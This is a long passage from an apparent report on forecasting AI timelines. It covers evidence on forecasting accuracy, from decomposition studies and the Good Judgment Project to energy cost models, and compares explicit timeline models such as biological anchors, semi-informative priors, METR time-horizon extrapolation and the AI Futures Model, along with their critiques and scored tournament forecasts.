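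A forecaster who distrusts a direct guess can estimate parts of the answer and multiply them, as in the calculation of remaining doublings and time per doubling. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested when this helps. (J. Scott Armstrong is a forecasting researcher, not the Armstrong who counted predictions about AI.) They recruited 280 people through advertisements in a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or in parts. They measured error as a ratio, so a score of 2 means an estimate was twice or half the true value.

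| Quantity (US unless stated) | Average error, direct | Average error, in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. Two of those reductions, for athletic shoes and men's trousers (not shown in the table), were small enough to be due to chance. Among the four small quantities, decomposition reduced the error for the circumference of a half-dollar coin and increased it for the other three, though only the increase for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance.

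Accuracy on large numbers typically improved about fourfold, measured by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement as 20-fold because they subtracted one ratio from the other, which exaggerates the effect. On small numbers, the typical error became about one and a half times as large.

People have little feel for very large numbers, so it helps to break one into smaller numbers they can picture. The method fails when the parts are no easier to estimate than the whole. To estimate the number of Argentine immigrants, participants had to start from the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two. They also disagreed about each part as much as about the final answer, and multiplying the parts compounded the errors.

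Decomposition helped mainly by preventing huge mistakes. Across all ten quantities, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of estimates made in parts came within 10% of the truth. Participants had expected 38.9% and 32.6% to be that close, so decomposition only slightly reduced their overconfidence.

These results narrowed an earlier claim by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, they concluded from an experiment with 151 people that decomposition improves judgement, especially when people know little about the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed that experiment and another, and found a gain on all nine problems with large, uncertain answers but no overall gain on the other six.

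The advice conflicts for HLMI. The answer is extremely uncertain, which favours decomposition, but a wait of 20 years is a small number that is easy to picture, which favours a direct estimate. Cotra's model replaces that wait with an amount of computation, far larger than any number in the experiment. Forecasters can reduce the resulting errors by looking up the parts that have been measured, which the participants couldn't do. Growth in computing power also makes some errors matter less to the date. If the available computing power rose tenfold every three years (an invented rate), being wrong by a factor of 100 about the amount needed would move the date by only six years.

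### The Good Judgment Project

The largest randomised test of forecasting procedures came from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2013, five university groups competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran on its own forecasters. More than 2,000 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took part in the first year. Over the two years, participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

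The project assigned most participants at random to work alone or in a team, with or without training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning online. At the end of the first year, the project took the 60 best performers, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of their own.

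Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.50 instead of 0.25. Lower is still better. These were the average scores in the second year, by when people made the forecast:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
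| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by 18%. The two together reduced error by 28%. People chose which questions to answer, so a group could have a lower average error because it picked easier ones, but training and teamwork still helped when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty. The benefit of training may be slightly larger than measured, because some people in the second year's untrained group had received a different kind of training the year before.

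Seeing other people's forecasts without talking to them helped less than working in a team. In the first year, some participants worked alone but could see the distribution of everybody's forecasts. In the middle two weeks, untrained people with this information scored 0.39, compared with 0.40 for those without it and 0.33 for those in teams. This comparison does not test pooling, in which an analyst combines the forecasts afterwards. The project also pooled forecasts, and Mellers and colleagues say that its algorithms made the combined forecasts more accurate, but they published those results separately.

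The 60 superforecasters had the most impressive scores, but they were not a random sample. Their advantage came from both their own ability and working alongside other excellent forecasters. If they had just been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second, and they did not. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) looked at 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts, and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted skill.

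Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, practically the same as untrained individuals scored in the last week. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the best people in the best conditions gained about as much accuracy as an ordinary forecaster gained by waiting a few months.

### Forecasts over decades

Few people have scored forecasts that look ten years or more ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and that others are precise but can't be checked, for example because an agency no longer reliably measures the quantity. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts but found the results hard to learn from, partly for these reasons.

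In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) assessed explicit probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of predicting them. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

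*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the accuracy of these forecasts as an AUC, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. On border changes, even the five-year forecasts, which were the easiest, scored only 0.86. The paper attributes the high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

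These are good results for expert judgement, but the AUC measures ranking, not calibration. Someone who gave 2% to every country that later acquired nuclear weapons and 1% to every other country would score a perfect 1 despite being badly wrong about how likely proliferation was.

Technology costs allow a more direct comparison of experts and models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from elicitation, in which interviewers ask specialists for a range of future costs. The others came from simple statistical models that extend past cost declines. One family of models assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and the other that they fall by a constant percentage each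 time cumulative production doubles.

The models did better overall. Their median forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs, and their wider ranges contained those costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, though they were still often too narrow. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that government policy and market forces had probably changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect.

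AI forecasts carry the same risk that experts and models will be wrong together. If experts form their intuitions by watching the same trends that the models extend, averaging the two removes little of the error when the trend changes. The energy results don't show which direction AI forecasts will err in, since energy specialists expected too little progress, while Simon and Minsky expected far too much.

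### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each was right, and agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess satisfies both conditions, while picking stocks and predicting politics years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people can feel just as sure when they have had nothing to learn from.

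Parts of an AI researcher's work meet the conditions for good intuition reasonably well. A researcher who trains models every week makes many predictions about what will work and learns within days whether they were right. That experience may support good hunches about which weakness the next system will overcome. But as methods change, old cues can stop working, as researchers at MIT found in the 1970s.

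Forecasting the date of HLMI fails the feedback condition completely, since no researcher has seen machines reach it. It may also fail the regularity condition. Capability has followed some smooth trends, but nobody has observed which point on a trend corresponds to doing every human task. A researcher with excellent intuition about the next model can therefore lack trustworthy intuition about HLMI, and the two kinds of intuition are likely to feel the same to the researcher.

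### Carrying the results over to one event

Overprecision is the finding most likely to apply to HLMI, because it appears among both students and professionals, and for future exchange rates as well as known facts. Its size varies, however. Ranges given with 80% confidence contained the true answer between 39% and 68% of the time, depending on who answered and how the experimenter asked. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), says that no mathematical fix will work consistently, though changing how people think about the question might help a lot. Multiplying every AI forecaster's range by 2.5 would correct for an average error that may not fit any of them.

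The lessons of the Good Judgment Project apply less well to HLMI. Its forecasters were trained to begin with similar past events, which are plentiful for an election or a resignation, but people disagree about what to compare HLMI with. Teamwork helps by spreading what individual members know, so it can't reveal what nobody knows. The project's forecasters also never had to predict events decades ahead, and even within a few months they were much less accurate early in a question than late. Training and teamwork should therefore help most with near-term questions about AI, which tournaments have started to include.

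Tetlock and colleagues' specialists ranked many countries, whereas HLMI is a single event. A specialist who knew which countries were closest to a bomb in 1997 earned a high score even without knowing when any of them would build one. The closest equivalent in AI would be to rank tasks by how soon machines will do them. Researchers may be good at that and still be wrong by decades about the last task, which sets the date of HLMI.

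The energy models forecast the cost of a technology in dollars by extending a record of that same cost. AI forecasters have records of computing power, test scores and time horizons, but they have to use judgement to decide how any of these relates to human-level work. The energy models' success is therefore only partial evidence that a model of HLMI will do well, and that evidence is weaker the more the model's forecast changes when a different expert makes that judgement.

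## Forecasts built from explicit models

An explicit model divides a forecast into quantities and a rule for combining them, so others can change one input and see how far the date moves. Forecasters have based such models on how much computation brains perform, how often ambitious research succeeds, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Other models simulate AI speeding up its own development. All these models still need guesses, but a reader can usually find and dispute them one at a time.

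### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone will be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. According to Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking Bioanchors*, the model treats computation as the main bottleneck, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure.

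The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. They range from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10^24 operations, to everything nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, roughly 10^41. Between them are estimates for training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. These depend on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, which could be seconds or years. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low.

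She then forecast how much computation a project could obtain in each future year:

money spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

The last factor counts as extra computation because a better algorithm needs fewer operations for the same result. Her chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability she assigns to the required computation being less than the amount affordable that year. Her median was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

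Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared these inputs with later events and found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices. But algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she expected. She had told readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the others. Over five years, the rate she expected would make each operation 3.7 times as effective, while the actual rate would make it 243 times as effective. To use invented numbers, suppose that raw computation grows fourfold a year and that training requires a millionfold increase in computation and algorithmic efficiency combined. The wait would be 8.4 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and 5.6 years at the faster one.

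The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020. His main criticism, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of its ecumenical approach, in which Cotra averaged the anchors' curves. Averaging makes sense if one anchor is right and nobody knows which. If the anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning would instead give a compromise curve narrower than either anchor's. For two invented anchors centred on 10^30 and 10^36 operations, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, averaging the curves gives a standard deviation of 3.6 powers of ten, while treating them as measurements gives 1.4. The anchors look more like rival theories than repeated measurements, so the wider curve is easier to defend, but someone has to choose how to combine them before the model can produce a date.

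Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probabilities of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Progress had been faster than she expected, and she thought that training on short tasks might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, so part of the 12-year shift came from forecasting an easier event.

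Using other people's inputs can change the date just as much. When Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with some of the superforecasters' inputs, it gave a chance of about 20% by 2050, compared with nearly 50% with Cotra's own inputs from 2020.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's model treats past years of AI research as failed trials. Its basic version does not consider brains or computing costs. According to the introduction published by Open Philanthropy, the model forecasts when programs will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Unlike HLMI, this target excludes physical work.

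Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains the inputs. The user chooses what counts as a trial, when the trials began, and the chance *f* that the first one would succeed. A fourth input, the number of "virtual successes" *v*, sets how firmly the user holds the initial estimate. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n/v).

With Davidson's central choice of 1/300 for the first-year chance (f), one virtual success, and 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 365. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers this to 1 in 430, and doubling it raises it to about 1 in 333. Keeping one virtual success but raising f to 1/100 gives 1 in 165. The forecast therefore depends far more on the first-year chance than on the number of virtual successes, which represents how firmly one holds that first-year chance.

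The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2100 is 364/444, which leaves an 18% chance of success by 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, also considers other kinds of trial and gives a central estimate of 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. His central estimate therefore puts the median date after 2100.

He also considered assigning some probability that AGI is impossible. If that probability starts at 20% (an invented figure), the 65 failures raise it to 23%, and the chance of success by 2100 falls from 18% to 14%. Another extension treats AGI as requiring several achievements. Both refinements are reasonable, but they add more inputs that nobody can measure.

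### Extending METR's time horizon

Most of the recent forecasting models use a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. When the leading systems' horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, they fall roughly on a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the time the horizon takes to double.

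Suppose that a system with a horizon of 16 hours has just appeared, as METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggested in spring 2026, and that a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for systems released since 2024 is 89 days. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, gives about 207 days, or roughly seven months. The wait is therefore

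7 × 89 days = 1.7 years, or 7 × 207 days = 4.0 years.

The first answer falls near the end of 2027 and the second in spring 2030. Both rates come from METR's data, so the difference depends only on which period is considered the better guide.

The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* attributes it to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it takes up a large share, so the essay predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027.

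METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the extrapolation covers a range that METR cannot yet measure well. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

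Uncertainty about a single system's score matters less. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times METR's best estimate, a difference of only 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at the fast rate.

A one-year horizon would not be HLMI, because the tasks are mostly software work and a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in many jobs. HLMI also requires machines to do physical work and to cost less than people. Even within software, the horizon depends on the kind of task. Ryan Greenblatt admits in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had been wrong about this, having found that AI could often complete very large programming jobs when the results were easy to check. He roughly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

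Greenblatt had made a stricter extrapolation the year before, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). If the length of tasks that systems could complete 80% of the time doubled every 170 days, it would reach one month in four years. He was not very confident in extending the trend that far. Growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of the period, which would delay the date, but the doubling time might also start to get much shorter.

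### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

AI 2027 is a detailed story about the next few years of AI, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. In the story, AI takes over nearly all of the leading company's programming early in 2027. It then speeds up research on its own successors and becomes far better than people at every cognitive task within about a year.

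AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the model published with the story, predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task that the leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend until it reaches a chosen horizon. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with the date when AI should reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and adds time for each remaining gap between doing well on the test and doing the real job. For both methods, a computer repeatedly draws values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast.

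Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the year in the title came from Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, not from the calculation. Kokotajlo had felt that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those. The timelines model came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the model as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning.

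In December 2025 the group published a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first target is an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of the model found this date in four steps:

1. Choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need.
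2. Estimate how much *effective compute* that takes. This is training computation, adjusted upward for better algorithms.
3. Project the growth of computing power and the research workforce, allowing for both to slow down.
4. Add the extra progress that comes from AI doing part of the research, and read off the date.

Later stages simulate AI learning to choose good experiments and then improving itself. A further milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the event in the Kokotajlo curve that Ord reproduced. The group calls its treatment of the step from research ability to this general ability very rough.

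One of the most influential choices is whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The authors favour this "superexponential" growth because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, which no finite horizon can represent. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take only

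5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

On this curve, seven doublings take 26 months and 17 take 42 months, so making the required horizon 1,000 times longer delays the date by only 16 months. With constant doublings, the same change would delay it by 50 months. The required horizon therefore matters less if growth is superexponential, but the forecast depends heavily on whether it is. When Kokotajlo switched his own version of the model to constant doublings, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

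### The criticism of AI 2027's model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) mainly criticises this curve. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, found no good theoretical reason for the curve and too little support for it in past data. The version labelled exponential was not actually exponential, because it also included AI speeding up research. titotal thought the benchmarks-and-gaps method was even worse, and objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on such models.

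Another objection applies particularly to the gaps. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they find new gaps each time they close the old ones. One of the scenario's authors agreed that forecasters should remember the early hopes for chess, but replied that earlier tests had more obviously fallen short of real programming work.

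Lifland corrected several faults titotal had found, and the revised model gave somewhat later dates. He still considered it the least bad timelines model available. He argued that publishing it let readers see where the authors' estimates came from and gave others something to improve. titotal accepted that the revision addressed some objections but thought most still stood.

*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and says titotal sometimes asked for too close a match. Strictness is still useful here, because a few years of data can fit both a constant doubling time and a shrinking one, and the two curves soon give forecasts that differ by years.

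The authors' later work supported part of the criticism. With every input at its median, the time-horizon method from AI 2027 put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. The new model put it in December 2031. The group attributed the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
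| New estimates of inputs, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

A programming error accounts for some of the first row. The group had also assumed, without noticing, that discoveries do not get harder as a field advances. They say these improvements to the calculation changed their views more than the new evidence about AI did. That is troubling for anyone who relied on the earlier date, but others could find the faults only because the group had published its calculation.

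### How a judgement moves the date

Three months later the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these medians for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their median forecasts for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median had been December 2030, and Lifland's had been January 2035.

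Because of METR's new data, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes log₂ 3, or 1.58, doublings. At four months each, that brings his forecast forward by about six months, although nobody had measured the horizon an automated coder needs.

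A rough calculation shows how much each change contributed. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching three years would take 12 doublings, and reaching one year would take 10.4. If the pace stays constant, the wait falls from 66 months (12 doublings of 5.5 months each) to 42 months (10.4 doublings of 4 months each). Of the 24 months saved, 18 come from the faster pace and 6 from the lower requirement. The 42 months would end in autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so his earlier date also depends on his assumptions that doublings will get shorter and that AI will speed up research.

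The latest update, published by the AI Futures Project on 16 August 2026, made the authors' timelines slightly shorter. It relies less on time horizons, partly because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The model now also uses company revenue and "coding uplift" (how many times faster engineers work with AI), and the authors give uplift the most weight.

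In a simple version of this method, the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is

log₂(19/1) × 5 months = 21 months,

which ends in May 2028. But the present uplift is itself hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that probably missed some of AI's keenest users. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, although employees may flatter their own tools. With his other inputs unchanged, the first figure puts the automated coder in spring 2030 and the second in September 2027.

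Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his inputs for it. The new forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays from regulation or deliberate pauses.

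### Grading the scenario

The AI 2027 story made dated predictions about test scores, computing power, revenue and other quantities. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the story's rapid rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

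By August the authors had revised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The change may be partly due to their method, since they had dropped some older predictions and now estimated AI's effect inside companies separately from its effect elsewhere. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the figure was 75%, or in early 2028 if it was 60%.

They also listed clear misses. In the story, China's government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors thought they would have heard if that had happened. AI was much less prominent than they had predicted in the public opinion survey they had chosen.

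The grades are reasonable evidence that the authors understood the near future well, although they graded their own predictions. But the grades cover only the part of the story before AI takes over research. A forecaster who expected the same early progress but no intelligence explosion afterwards would have earned similar grades on most of these predictions. Because the story's dates came from Kokotajlo's median estimate, the grades are better evidence about his judgement than about the timelines model.

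### Ranges within and between models

The published ranges are wide even for a single model.

| Model and source of inputs | Event | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra (2020) | Transformative AI | 2052 | 2036 to 2100 |
| Semi-informative priors, Davidson | AGI, cognitive tasks only | After 2100 | 5% to 35% chance by 2100 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
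| Benchmarks-and-gaps, Nikola Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| AI Futures Model, adjusted by Lifland, 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |

The last four rows give 80% ranges. The benchmarks-and-gaps figures come from *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which includes results from three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. With the same model and target, the three sets of inputs gave medians only five years apart, but each range covers at least 19 years. Most of the uncertainty here was within each forecast rather than between forecasts, the reverse of the pattern for Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians were far apart.

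The medians of different models are much further apart, ranging from 2027 to after 2100. Part of that gap arises because some models forecast programming ability and others forecast broader abilities, and part comes from the progress AI made between 2020 and 2025. But the gap is still large when the targets are similar. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, while Davidson's central median for AI that matches humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is later than 2100. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what current systems can do, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on it. Averaging the two dates would hide Davidson and Kokotajlo's disagreement about how much weight to give a few years of rapid progress against decades without success.

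Models with similar forecasts may also share a weakness. AI 2027's time-horizon method and the original AI Futures Model both relied on METR's trend. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the AI Futures Model by a METR researcher. If the trend overstates how useful AI is in real work, all three models will give dates that are too early.

### Open assumptions and false precision

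The main advantage of a model over an intuitive forecast is that people can find out where it went wrong. Anyone who thought 30% a year was too low for algorithmic progress could have replaced that number in Cotra's model and kept the rest. An intuitive forecast is much harder to correct. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He had forgotten exactly why, but thought it was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, and attributed the change to an early version of the timelines model and some unexpectedly high scores on RE-Bench.

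Greenblatt's forecasts show the same difficulty. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After thinking more carefully, he decided that his forecast for the automated coder was close to Lifland's and that he expected broader abilities to arrive later than he had first said. He remarked that his views were not very stable on reflection.

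A model can also make a guess look like a measurement. One simple method extends the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion. This takes

ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years,

or until the end of 2031. The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that one industry keeps growing at the same rate until it makes up most of the world economy. The AI Futures Project admits there is "something silly" about the method, yet gives it some weight.

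News coverage can make a forecast look even more exact. After the December 2025 update, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of superhuman AI. The group complained that some had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one, and had presented Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so that comparison exaggerates any delay. The group also had to explain that it had never been confident about 2027, though the scenario's name suggested otherwise.

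The false precision is mostly in the headline year, since the full ranges in the table are very wide. The authors also say openly that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo did not know whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. Going from one to the other takes about ten doublings, or 3.4 years even if each doubling takes only four months. More precise measurements from METR would not reduce that uncertainty.

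The modellers also weigh their models' output against their own judgment. AI 2027's model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He chose 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes, and he later thought his date looked better. He similarly moved the AI Futures Model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the late end of its range from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly followed the model in December 2025. His intuition was that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but the model gave later dates and he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

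Models therefore tend to change an intuitive range more than they narrow it. They connect the range to things people can check, such as doubling times or how much faster engineers work. They also help forecasters see why they disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that two forecasters can expect the same test scores and still be decades apart on HLMI because they disagree about how much the tests reveal about real work. Evidence about AI's effect on real work might settle that disagreement, but new scores won't.

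The ranges may not shrink steadily as data improves. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its uncertainty should fall on average as evidence arrives, but might grow if progress turned out slower than expected. Computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly in later decades, so each remaining step would take longer, and the same uncertainty about how many steps remain would span more years.

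## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

Many of the people who forecast HLMI have also predicted test scores, company revenue and other results that are now known. On the early questions, both experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than AI made. Some later forecasts were much closer. So far, the date a person gives for HLMI has been only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the next year's results.

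### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they argued with teammates. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the institute rewarded accuracy and offered prizes for good written reasons. It could not wait until 2100 to pay people, so on distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages careful work but does not correct errors that all the forecasters share.

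Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute compared them with the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

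| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters have 0.82. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

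The four misses in the same direction are not four separate pieces of evidence, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results were so closely linked that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters were badly wrong about how fast language models would improve, and that one error probably accounts for most of the misses in the table.

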